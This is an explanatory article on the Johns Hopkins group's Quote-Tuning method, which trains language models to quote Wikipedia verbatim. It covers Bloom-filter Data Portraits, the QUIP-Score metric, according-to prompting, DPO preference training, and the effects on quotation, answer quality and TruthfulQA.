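# Quote-Tuning: Benjamin Van Durme and colleagues on training language models to quote their sources verbatim

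## Measuring quotation and asking for it by prompt, 2023

Quote-Tuning trains a language model to quote more passages word for word from a trusted body of text, such as Wikipedia, so that readers can easily check its statements against a source. Zhang, Marone and colleagues introduced the method in *Verifiable by Design* (2024). It grew out of two 2023 papers by members of the same group at Johns Hopkins University. One was about how to check quickly whether a string of text occurs in a huge dataset, and the other was about whether a model will quote more if a user simply asks it to.

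Language models write falsehoods as fluently as truths, and this problem prompted the work. Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations. The usual remedy is to have the model cite sources, which helps only if the source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Hello Rayo's *New study*, a news story about chatbots and medical questions, mentions earlier research that checked over 500 citations produced by three chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and ScholarGPT. Just 32% of them were accurate, and nearly half were partly or wholly made up. Another remedy is retrieval, in which a search system fetches documents for the model to draw on, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the answer can still depart from the documents.

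Language models also memorize, verbatim, a good deal of their pre-training corpus, the very large body of text from which they first learn to predict words. Most research treats this as a hazard because private or copyrighted material can leak out. The Johns Hopkins group saw that it could also be useful, because when a model recites text memorized from a trustworthy source, readers can check it against the original character by character.

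Benjamin Van Durme researches language processing at Johns Hopkins. He is the second of two authors on the paper about searching datasets, the last of six on the prompting paper, and an equal adviser with Daniel Khashabi on the Quote-Tuning paper.

### The Data Portrait

To find out whether an answer quotes a corpus, somebody has to look up the answer's strings in it, and these corpora are big. The Pile, a public dataset for training language models that includes a copy of Wikipedia, holds 825 gibibytes of documents. Reading through it for every query is slow. An index is faster but takes up more room than the text: Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, list one search index at 1.8 times the size of its dataset and another structure at 1.9 times. Their proposal was that whoever builds a dataset should also publish a searchable record of it, a Data Portrait. The essential job of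 such a record is the membership check: given a string, does the dataset contain it? (The authors call this membership inference, a name that other researchers use for statistical tests of what went into a model's training.)

Their own portrait uses a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970. It starts as a long row of bits, all zero. To store a string, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. The filter doesn't keep the string itself. To look up a string later, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is zero, the string was never stored, because storing it would have set them all to one. A Bloom filter therefore gives no false negatives. If all the bits are one, the string is probably in the data, but it may be a false positive, which happens occasionally when other strings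 have set the same bits.

More bits per string make false positives rarer. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits, for an intended error rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, the portrait of the whole Pile fits into 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the dataset's size, and a lookup takes milliseconds. A rate of one in ten thousand would have required about 36 gigabytes.

They tested the filter on a mixture of passages from the Pile and paragraphs from *New York Times* articles of August 2023, which could not be in the Pile because that dataset dates from 2020. A passage counted as part of the Pile if its longest match covered more than 90% of it. This rule sorted every passage correctly and took 0.015 seconds per document, while a conventional search engine took over 11 seconds to reach the same accuracy. On single 50-character strings from the newspaper text, the false positive rate was 7 in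 10,000. Some of the other hits were real matches but coincidental. For example, the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" fills almost 50 characters by itself and appears in both the articles and the Pile.

The filter stores neither the text nor its location, so a hit shows only that a string occurs somewhere in the corpus. A reader who wants the Wikipedia article behind a quoted sentence has to search for it separately. Marone and Van Durme accepted this limitation deliberately, because some owners who cannot redistribute their data for legal or commercial reasons could still release a portrait made of hashes.

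The original portrait also saves space by storing only consecutive, non-overlapping tiles of 50 characters from each document. A document of 1,000 characters makes 20 entries this way, whereas storing every 50-character string in it would take 951. The tile boundaries could fall anywhere in a query, so the program slides a 50-character window along it one character at a time and checks each position. A copied passage produces a hit once every 50 positions, and the program joins hits that are exactly 50 characters apart into one longer run. A copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain a whole tile, but a shorter one may not, in which case it produces no hit.

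That is good enough for checking whether a document went into a dataset. Tiling also protects the data somewhat, since anyone who knows one true tile would have to guess the next 50 characters all at once to reconstruct the text.

The first uses were all for detecting overlap with training data. Marone and Van Durme found a complete document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut translation test inside the Pile, so a good score on that document may partly reflect memorization. A plug-in for programmers used a similar portrait of a code dataset to highlight output from the model StarCoder wherever it matched the model's training data.

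### QUIP-Score

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, turned the lookup into a measure of how much a model quotes. They named it QUIP-Score, for Quoted Information Precision. List every run of 25 consecutive characters in an answer (a character 25-gram, about five English words), look each of them up in the trusted corpus, and take the share that occurs there. For an answer $Y$ with the list of 25-grams $G(Y)$, and a corpus $C$:

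$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C)=\frac{1}{|G(Y)|}\sum_{g\in G(Y)}\mathbb{1}_C(g)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(g)$ is 1 if the string $g$ occurs in $C$ and 0 otherwise. A test set's score is the average over its answers. Most of the experiments use the Wikipedia portion of the Pile as the trusted corpus.

For the formula to work as intended, the filter has to hold all the overlapping 25-grams in the corpus. If it were tiled, holding only every 25th string, an answer copied whole from Wikipedia would match in about one lookup in 25 and score about 4%. Weller and colleagues don't state this requirement explicitly, but they assume it in their storage figures. They estimate that an ordinary Python set would need around 1.5 terabytes for all the 25-grams in Wikipedia. For a sample of 100 million strings, the set took 11,107 mebibytes and the Bloom filter 163. By that ratio, the filter for Wikipedia alone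 would take about 22 gigabytes, nearly as much as the tiled portrait of the entire Pile.

For example, a 200-character answer contains 200 − 25 + 1 = 176 character 25-grams. If one 96-character run also appears in Wikipedia, and no 25-gram extending beyond that run does, then 96 − 25 + 1 = 72 of the 25-grams are hits, and the score is 72/176, or 41%. Three separate 48-character runs would give 24 hits each, for the same total of 72 and the same score.

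The first answer may well contain a complete sentence from Wikipedia, while the second contains three fragments of eight or nine words, joined by the model's own words. Zhang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their later work, and add that a few long quotations are preferable to many short ones. The formula does slightly favor long quotations, because the first 24 characters of each run don't count, so the three fragments had to cover 144 characters to match what the single run achieved with 96. But this preference is weak, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which kind of answer produced it.

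The lookup also requires exact matches. One changed letter in the middle of a copied sentence stops 25 strings from matching, and a difference in capitals or spacing has the same effect, so Weller and colleagues regard the score as a lower bound on quoting. They count characters because models divide text into tokens in different ways. The score measures precision, the share of the answer that matches, and doesn't penalize omissions or straying off topic, so a Wikipedia paragraph on the wrong subject would score close to 100%.

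To check whether the score tracks quotation in practice, Weller and colleagues scored texts whose origin they knew. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, and random documents from the Pile scored about 17%. Text can score well above zero without deliberate quotation because 25 characters is short enough for names and stock phrases to match by coincidence. In a large subset of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme had found that 7.5% of 25-character strings recur elsewhere in the subset, against 1.6% of 50-character strings. An answer that scores 33% is therefore probably less than one-third deliberate quotation, since a fair part of the overlap would occur anyway.

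Weller and colleagues also tested whether the score is related to truthfulness. They checked 50 answers from each of four score bands and found hallucinations in 10, 11, 6 and 3 of them, from the lowest band to the highest (20%, 22%, 12% and 6%). The trend is encouraging, but the top and bottom bands differ by only seven answers, and the comparison cannot show causation. A high score may partly reflect an easy question, since models quote more on subjects that their training data covers heavily, and they presumably make fewer mistakes there too. Zhang and colleagues later cited this work as demonstrating that more quoting leads to fewer hallucinations, but the sample supports only the looser claim that the two tend to go together.

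### According-to prompting

Weller and colleagues then used the measure to test according-to prompting, which adds an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the end of a question and involves no training. Any extra sentence in a prompt may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning, so they wrote eight versions of the instruction, along with three counter-prompts that pointed the model to Reddit or GitHub or told it to avoid Wikipedia. If the model responds to the meaning, the counter-prompts should lower the score.

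They tried all of these on ChatGPT with four sets of questions. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, HotpotQA needs two steps of reasoning, and ELI5 collects questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The first three call for answers of a few words, too short to measure, so the researchers had the model add an explanation and used that to measure quotation. These are some of the results on Natural Questions, where exact match is the percentage of short answers identical to a reference answer:

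| Instruction after the question | QUIP-Score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| "Respond without using any information from Wikipedia in your response." | 32.0 | 32.0 |
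| "Respond by using information from Github in your response." | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 31.6 |

The best instruction raised the score from 32.8 to 37.0. In the 200-character answer of the example above, a gain of 4.2 percentage points is about seven more matching strings, the same as extending an existing quotation by seven characters, or roughly one word. The effect is real and consistent in direction, but no reader would notice it in a single answer.

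The prompt that announced a direct quotation barely raised the amount of quotation and lowered accuracy by more than five points. Telling the model not to use Wikipedia also had little effect, and on ELI5 the quotation score rose slightly, from 24.1 to 24.7. Naming a different source reduced quotation from Wikipedia far more. These results suggest that the model shifts towards the style and content it associates with the named source, rather than picking out memorized passages and reciting or withholding them on demand.

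Weller and colleagues then tested the best instruction on other models. Relative gains ranged from 5.0% for Koala, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA to 105% for FLAN-T5 XXL on ELI5, where the score rose from 14.9 to 30.6. FLAN-T5 XXL had started below the level of random documents from the Pile, so doubling its score brought it to about where ChatGPT stood with a prompt. OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 gained 14 to 17% across the four datasets, and GPT-4, which they ran only on ELI5 because of the cost, gained 17.6%. Nobody outside the companies knows which copy of Wikipedia the closed models were trained on. GPT-J provides a check because it was pre-trained on the Pile itself, and its instruction-tuned version gained 12 to 18%.

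The effect on accuracy is less clear. Text-Davinci-003 improved from 24.3 to 29.3 on Natural Questions, while ChatGPT fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on TriviaQA with the instruction that had worked best for quoting. The smaller models could not produce an answer and an explanation together, so the researchers had them answer first and added the Wikipedia instruction only when asking for an explanation. Their results therefore don't show whether the instruction affects accuracy.

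ROUGE-L, the metric used for ELI5, measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference. Scores fell by 2 to 4% for Text-Davinci-003, GPT-4 and GPT-J and rose for Koala and FLAN-T5. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, since the references come from Reddit and the instruction steers the model towards Wikipedia. An early version of the paper listed ROUGE-L gains of about 20% for Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-J, apparently because it gave raw scores instead of percentages. The version that Weller and colleagues published in March 2024 shows the decreases.

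The score also rose with sources other than Wikipedia. The group built two more portraits, one of articles from the medical database PubMed and one of the United States tax code, and tested ChatGPT again. On questions about PubMed abstracts that the model could not see, the score rose from 54.1 to 59.6. On a set of tax cases, it rose from 4.4 to 13.3, and accuracy rose from 52% to 55%. The gain on questions from the American medical licensing exam was under one point.

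Whether the instruction works depends partly on a model's size and on whether it was trained to follow instructions. Small FLAN-T5 models scored the same with the instruction as without it, and OpenAI's small models scored worse with it. The large models in both families scored clearly better with it. The instruction had little effect on the 11-billion-parameter T5 model, which was not trained to follow instructions, while FLAN-T5, its instruction-tuned counterpart, quoted about twice as much when asked. So a model seems to need both a large enough memory and the ability to act on the request.

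The last factor is how well the pre-training corpus covers the subject. Weller and colleagues grouped questions by how often the people or things in the question and its answer appear together in the Pile, with up to 400 questions from each dataset in a group. ChatGPT's scores rose with that frequency, and more steeply with the instruction than without it. The instruction therefore helps least on obscure subjects, where readers who want to check an answer have the most trouble finding a source.

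Weller and colleagues warn that a grounded answer, one that quotes its source, can still be wrong. In one of their examples, they asked the instruction-tuned GPT-J to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires". Without the grounding instruction, it answered "Only you can see me". With the instruction, it answered "Only you can remember" and explained how human memory works. Both answers were wrong, but the second explanation matched Wikipedia better than the first.

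Weller and colleagues proposed the prompts to help reduce hallucination, and they encouraged other researchers to try them with retrieval. A prompt can only draw on a model's existing tendency to recite text, and the group next used training to strengthen that tendency.

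## The Quote-Tuning method, April 2024

In the 2023 experiments, QUIP-Score measured how much a model had quoted. Quote-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues first released in April 2024, uses the same score to select training data. The model writes many answers to a question, a program ranks them by how much they quote Wikipedia, and training makes answers like the top-ranked ones more likely. Because this training changes the model's weights, users no longer have to add "according to Wikipedia" to their questions. The method needs no human labels, because the program does the ranking, and no retrieval, because the model quotes from memory.

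### Choosing the pairs

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Zhang and colleagues built two such datasets. For question answering, they took 20,000 questions from Natural Questions and had Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot from Meta with 7 billion parameters, answer them. For text completion, they gave the first 32 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages to the plain Llama 2 7B, which has no chatbot training, and had it continue the text. The procedure is the same for both:

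1. Sample 32 answers to the prompt from the model.
2. Compute the QUIP-Score of each answer against the Wikipedia portion of the Pile.
3. Find the pairs of answers whose scores differ by more than 0.1 and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. Length is in tokens, and the percentage is relative to the shorter answer.
4. From these, take the pair with the highest average score and mark its higher-scoring answer as better. If no pair qualifies, discard the prompt.

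Here is an invented example with four answers instead of 32. Answers A, B, C and D score 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.30 and are 120, 118, 125 and 117 tokens long.

| Pair | Score gap | Length difference | Average score | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.07 | 1.7% | 0.585 | No |
| A–C | 0.14 | 4.2% | 0.550 | Yes |
| A–D | 0.32 | 2.6% | 0.460 | Yes |
| B–C | 0.07 | 5.9% | 0.515 | No |
| B–D | 0.25 | 0.9% | 0.425 | Yes |
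| C–D | 0.18 | 6.8% | 0.390 | Yes |

A–B has the highest average, but its scores are too close together. The rule selects A–C, which has the next highest average, with A as the better answer. A is also the better answer in A–D, and the gap in scores is wider, but D's score makes the average lower. The rule therefore tends to pair a heavily quoting answer with another that also quotes a fair amount.

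The algorithm printed in the paper doesn't quite follow this rule. It sorts the answers by score, compares the top one with each of the others in turn, and moves on to the second only if the top one can't be paired. Suppose C scored 0.44 and was 108 tokens long. It would be too short to pair with A but could pair with B, for an average of 0.495. The printed loop would stop earlier, at A–D, with an average of 0.46. The two versions often agree, and where they differ, the loop has the advantage of always using the highest-scoring answer that can be paired.

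Thirty-two answers make 496 pairs, so nearly every prompt has at least one that qualifies. The 20,000 questions yielded 19,881 pairs, and the 20,000 Wikipedia openings yielded 19,989. The second figure is probably higher because Zhang and colleagues fixed the length of the continuations at 128 tokens, so the length rule excludes few pairs. They kept only one pair per prompt to preserve the mix of prompts, since questions with hundreds of qualifying pairs would otherwise have dominated the training. Other researchers have trained on all available pairs, and Zhang and colleagues left that option to future work.

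### Direct preference optimization

The pairs then serve as training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

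Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward function $r(x,y)$, the best model under that penalty has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities plus a term containing the constant. Nobody can realistically compute this constant, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the standard formula for preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the constant cancels out. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair:

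$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad\rho(y)=\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. Lambert's lecture slides show the calculation in four lines of code.

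At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +4 for the better answer and −4 for the worse one. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for question answering, so the input to the logistic function is 0.05 × (4 − (−4)) = 0.4. Its output is about 0.60, which gives a loss of about 0.51.

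A log-ratio of +4 means that the better answer as a whole has become about 55 times as likely. In an answer of 120 tokens, this is an average increase of about 3% in the probability of each token.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same two log-ratios would give a loss of 0.37, so a larger $\beta$ lowers the loss with less movement away from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.05 by tuning on a small development set and used the usual default of 0.1 for text completion. Each training step gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.40.

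The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so −2 and −10 would give the same value as +4 and −4. The better answer can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the worse one falls further. The QUIP-Scores are used only to choose which answers form a pair and which of the two is better. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect the loss, so a pair with a gap of 0.11 counts as much as one with a gap of 0.50.

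After training, the reward implied by the question-answering model's probabilities ranked 86.3% of held-out pairs in the same order as QUIP-Score.

### Running it

The code that Zhang and colleagues published for the 2025 version of the paper follows these steps closely. A user formats the prompts as a dataset and generates the 32 answers per prompt on a server running vLLM, a program for generating text quickly. A second server holds the Data Portrait of Wikipedia and returns QUIP-Scores. Users can set up their own or use the group's online server. One script scores the answers and another picks the pairs. The user then trains the model with a modified copy of the original DPO code, converts the result to a standard file format and evaluates it. The scripts also depend on a second repository, from a project on controllable safety, for shared generation and training code.

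Quote-Tuning uses the lookup server only to score the training answers and for the final evaluation. The trained model answers questions without it and can't check whether a sentence it has just produced is in Wikipedia. Its answers also don't mark the quotations, so anyone who wants to see which parts are verbatim has to run the finished text through a Data Portrait.

Quote-Tuning requires most of its computation before the model goes into use. The developers generate 32 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, or 640,000 in total, but they do this only once. The obvious alternative, best-of-32 reranking, requires no training. It samples 32 answers to every question a user asks and shows the one with the highest QUIP-Score. This multiplies the computation needed for generation by 32 for as long as the model is in use, and it requires the lookup every time.

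### Reasons for the design

In Quote-Tuning, both the better and the worse answers come from the model itself. Wikipedia passages would score close to 100% as the better answers, but the model may never have memorized a passage from outside, and training on it would then teach new material instead of bringing out what the model has already memorized. Such a passage also differs from the model's own answers in style, length and much else, and the model could learn to favor any of those differences. Two answers from the same model to the same question differ in fewer ways. Zhang and colleagues did try plain fine-tuning on the reference answers from Natural Questions, which come from Wikipedia, and found it ineffective.

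Zhang and colleagues cite *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) on the value of training a model on its own output. That paper compared methods of training on preferences and found that it generally helps to sample fresh answers from the model during training and to explicitly lower the probability of bad answers. Both help most when the starting model rarely gives the best answers, which describes heavy quotation quite well.

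Quote-Tuning has only the second feature in full. It samples all its answers before training starts, so they become less like what the model would produce as its weights change. Tajwar and colleagues class DPO itself as an offline method for this reason.

It is unclear how much the worse answers contribute. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of varying quality. When they improved the better answers and kept the worst ones fixed, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answers fixed and varied the worse ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When the model generated the worse answers during training, DPO did barely better than ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers alone (37.6% against 35.8%). Fine-tuning only on whichever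 of the 32 answers quotes most might therefore achieve much of what Quote-Tuning does, although Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest otherwise.

Pan and colleagues also derived the model that DPO converges to, assuming for simplicity that the better and worse answers are drawn independently. Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on how much more often that answer appears as the better one than as the worse one. An answer that was impossible for the starting model remains impossible, so in this idealized case Quote-Tuning can only amplify recitation that the model was already capable of.

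The preference for a high average score looks sound in one respect and questionable in another. It favors strong better answers, which Pan and colleagues found to matter most. But it also favors small gaps, and Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that very small gaps train poorly. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and tried DPO with pairs from different points in the distribution of scores. The better answer in these four cases came from the top end, and only the worse one changed much:

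| Better answer | Worse answer | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1 above the mean | 34.6% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | At the mean | 47.8% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2 below the mean | 48.2% |
| Highest of all | Lowest of all | 43.1% |

Quote-Tuning's minimum gap of 10 percentage points is roughly 1.3 standard deviations on this scale. On Natural Questions, the best of 32 answers from the untrained model scored about 15 points above a typical one, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.5 points if the scores for each question follow a normal curve. The minimum gap therefore lies between the first two rows of the table, where results improve steeply as the gap widens. The length rule often removes the nearest candidates, so actual gaps are probably larger than the minimum, but a higher threshold might well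 have worked better. The comparison is loose because Xiao and colleagues were training for general helpfulness, not quotation.

Zhang and colleagues added the length rule because training on preferences tends to make answers longer. They cite *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which found that reinforcement learning raised the average length of answers to one set of web questions from 100 tokens to 230. Only 2% of the gain in reward there came from anything other than length. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, simulated judges preferred the result to the original model's answers 56% of the time, almost as often as with the real reward model (58%). The length rule removes this shortcut by matching the two answers in length. With quotation, the bias turned out to be towards shorter answers, which the rule also guards against.

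The choice of corpus needs the most care because the procedure isn't specific to Wikipedia. If the portrait were built from private emails or copyrighted novels, the procedure would train the model to recite those. Zhang and colleagues argue for using only trusted, public sources. They acknowledge that an attacker could use similar methods to extract sensitive text, though auditors might also use them to find out what a model was trained on. The corpus must also have been in the model's pre-training data, or the model would have nothing to recite. Llama 2's training data isn't public, but Zhang and colleagues presume that it included Wikipedia because so many developers train on it.

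## Results on quotation and truthfulness, 2024 to 2025

Quote-Tuning increased quotation from Wikipedia in every test Zhang and colleagues ran. They compared each trained model with its untrained version and, for Llama 2, with according-to prompting and best-of-32 reranking. They also gave ELI5 questions to the model trained on Natural Questions, to see whether it would still quote more on a different kind of question. The version published in 2025 added three newer chat models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Starling 7B.

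### Quotation

These are the average QUIP-Scores, in percent:

| Model and test | Untrained | According-to prompting | Best-of-32 reranking | Quote-Tuning | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 19.6 | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ELI5 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B, text completion | 25.7 | – | 47.9 | 59.2 | 33.5 | 130% |
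| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 33.0 | – | – | 43.0 | 10.0 | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | – | – | 44.9 | 14.9 | 50% |
| Starling 7B, Natural Questions | 33.8 | – | – | 44.4 | 10.6 | 31% |

The 130% gain in the abstract is the relative gain in text completion, where the score rose by 33.5 percentage points. In question answering, the gains were 10 to 20 points. In an earlier version of the abstract, Zhang and colleagues gave the range as "55% to 130%". The newer models' gains fell below that range, and the published abstract gives only "up to 130%".

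The average answer from the trained Llama 2 quotes more than the best of 32 answers from the untrained one. This four-point lead is larger than it looks. If the scores for each question follow a normal curve with the standard deviation of 7.5 points estimated earlier, only about one in 200 of the untrained model's answers would reach the trained model's average of 54.5. Reranking would then need well over 100 samples per question to match that average.

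It is less clear that Quote-Tuning beats reranking on the newer models, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try reranking on them. On Llama 2, reranking added 15.5 points on Natural Questions, more than Quote-Tuning added on any of the three newer models. Part of the shortfall may come from $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues tuned for Llama 2 but left at the default of 0.1 for the newer models. The default holds a model closer to its starting point.

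According-to prompting raised Llama 2's score by only a little over one point on each set of questions, and made its answers 12% longer on Natural Questions and 26% longer on ELI5. The base model used for text completion can't follow instructions, so Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on real Wikipedia continuations instead. That raised the score by only 3.4 points, to 29.1.

In the text completion test, the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia passages. Quote-Tuning more than doubled the QUIP-Score, but overlap with the real continuations, measured by ROUGE-L, rose only from 21.8 to 23.1. Most of the extra matches therefore probably come from elsewhere in Wikipedia, and many may be phrases common to a lot of articles.

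The paper's main example shows both useful quotation and this kind of stock phrase. Asked who has won American professional basketball's Most Valuable Player award the most times, the untrained Llama 2 named LeBron James, then credited two other players with five awards each and James with "4 championships". The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who "has won the award a record six times", and scored 60.6, compared with 3.9 for the untrained model's answer. A reader can confirm the claim from a nearly identical sentence in Wikipedia.

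However, the trained model also wrote out "Most Valuable Player (MVP)" and "National Basketball Association (NBA)", where the untrained model used only the abbreviations. Both phrases are longer than 25 characters and surely occur in Wikipedia, so they raise the score without giving the reader anything new to check. In an answer about the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, the trained model likewise expanded "ABC" to "American Broadcasting Company (ABC)".

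Other examples in the paper are less favorable to the trained model. Asked for the maximum data rate of a wireless standard, the untrained model gave the right figure in one short sentence and scored 7.1. The trained model gave the same figure, added the standard's history and uses, and scored 32.3, but a reader verifying its whole answer would have more to check. Asked how many countries Cadbury sells chocolate in, the trained model scored 73.8. It attributed its figure to the company's website, which it could not consult, and named Kraft Foods Group as the owner, whereas the Wikipedia reference gives Mondelez International.

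### Answer quality and general ability

Zhang and colleagues used ROUGE-L and two other automatic measures to check whether the answers got worse. BARTScore also compares an answer with a reference, but it does so through the probabilities of a language model called BART, and scores closer to zero are better. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and they treat a lower value as a sign of fluency. Each cell gives the value before and after Quote-Tuning, with length in tokens:

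| Model and test | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | Perplexity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 22.4 → 24.2 | −3.99 → −3.93 | 4.96 → 3.78 | 115.9 → 117.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ELI5 | 18.8 → 18.3 | −4.78 → −4.84 | 3.93 → 3.55 | 179.8 → 179.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, text completion | 21.8 → 23.1 | −4.95 → −5.02 | 9.03 → 5.39 | Fixed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 22.5 → 25.7 | −3.97 → −3.82 | 5.03 → 3.13 | 136.7 → 118.3 |
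| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 21.4 → 24.4 | −4.03 → −3.97 | 7.60 → 5.76 | 60.1 → 57.4 |
| Starling 7B, Natural Questions | 22.7 → 23.8 | −3.83 → −3.82 | 2.81 → 2.70 | 156.1 → 150.8 |

Answer quality did not collapse, but the scores are only weak evidence that it improved. The references for Natural Questions are Wikipedia passages, so a model that quotes Wikipedia more will overlap with them more, even if its answers are no better. On ELI5, where the references come from Reddit, both scores that compare answers with the reference got slightly worse.

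Perplexity has a similar problem, because the model that measures it has presumably memorized much of Wikipedia too, and memorized text is easy to predict. For the question-answering tests, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama 2 7B, the base version of the chatbot in the first two rows. For text completion, they switched to Mistral 7B to avoid using Llama 2 to evaluate its own output. They attribute the better perplexity to Wikipedia's careful editing, which may be part of the explanation. They did not have people rate the answers.

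The trained Llama 2 also lost a little on all four tests of general ability:

- MMLU (exam questions across many subjects): 46.38 to 45.65
- GSM8K (school mathematics): 20.92 to 19.79
- BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks): 40.21 to 39.47
- HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation): 75.51 to 73.96

The losses are between 0.7 and 1.6 points. They would matter little for most uses, though the drop in mathematics is about 5% of a score that was already low.

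Zhang and colleagues tested the method without its rule that the two answers in a pair must have similar lengths. Answers shrank from 117.6 tokens to 105.9 on Natural Questions and from 179.6 to 154.3 on ELI5. The untrained model's QUIP-Scores on Natural Questions peak at around 100 tokens, so choosing pairs by score alone tends to favor answers of about that length. Quotation fell by only 0.9 points on each set of questions without the rule. The rule's main benefit is keeping changes in length from complicating the comparison.

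### TruthfulQA

Quote-Tuning rewards quotation without checking whether answers are true. To find out whether truthfulness changed anyway, Zhang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Language models can pick up such misconceptions from the web, and in the original tests larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, then wrote the other 380 without testing them.

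An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is always truthful. The benchmark therefore also measures informativeness, which is whether the answer helps with the question. In the original study, people judged the answers, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 agreed with their verdicts on truthfulness 90 to 96% of the time. The model behind that judge is no longer available for fine-tuning, so Zhang and colleagues trained two new judges from davinci-002, a larger GPT-3 model, on the original human labels. They don't report how accurate the new judges are.

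There is also a multiple-choice version, in which the model doesn't write anything. MC1 is the share of questions on which it gives the one correct answer a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. MC2 allows several correct answers and measures how much of the probability falls on them. The results for Llama 2 7B Chat were as follows:

| Measure | Untrained | Quote-Tuning | Change in points |
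|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 54.2 | 61.8 | +7.6 |
| Informative | 92.0 | 89.5 | −2.5 |
| Both truthful and informative | 46.6 | 51.5 | +4.9 |
| MC1 | 30.2 | 32.8 | +2.6 |
| MC2 | 45.3 | 47.9 | +2.6 |

Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the number of questions allows a rough estimate. If the two models' answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% intervals for the gains are about 3 to 12 points for truthfulness, 0 to 10 for answers that are both truthful and informative, and −2 to 7 for MC1. The real intervals are probably narrower because both models answered the same questions. The gain in truthfulness is fairly secure, but the gain in MC1 is only about 21 questions and could be due to chance.

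Three of the paper's examples show different kinds of change. The untrained model said the sun looks yellow from space, while the trained model correctly said white. When asked who first defined insanity as doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results, the untrained model replied that people often attribute the line to Albert Einstein. The trained model said the same but added that it is unclear whether he ever said it. The judge marked the first answer false and the second true, although the first is literally correct. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, the untrained model said they are not known for it, and the trained model said it had no information. The judge rated both answers truthful but only the first informative.

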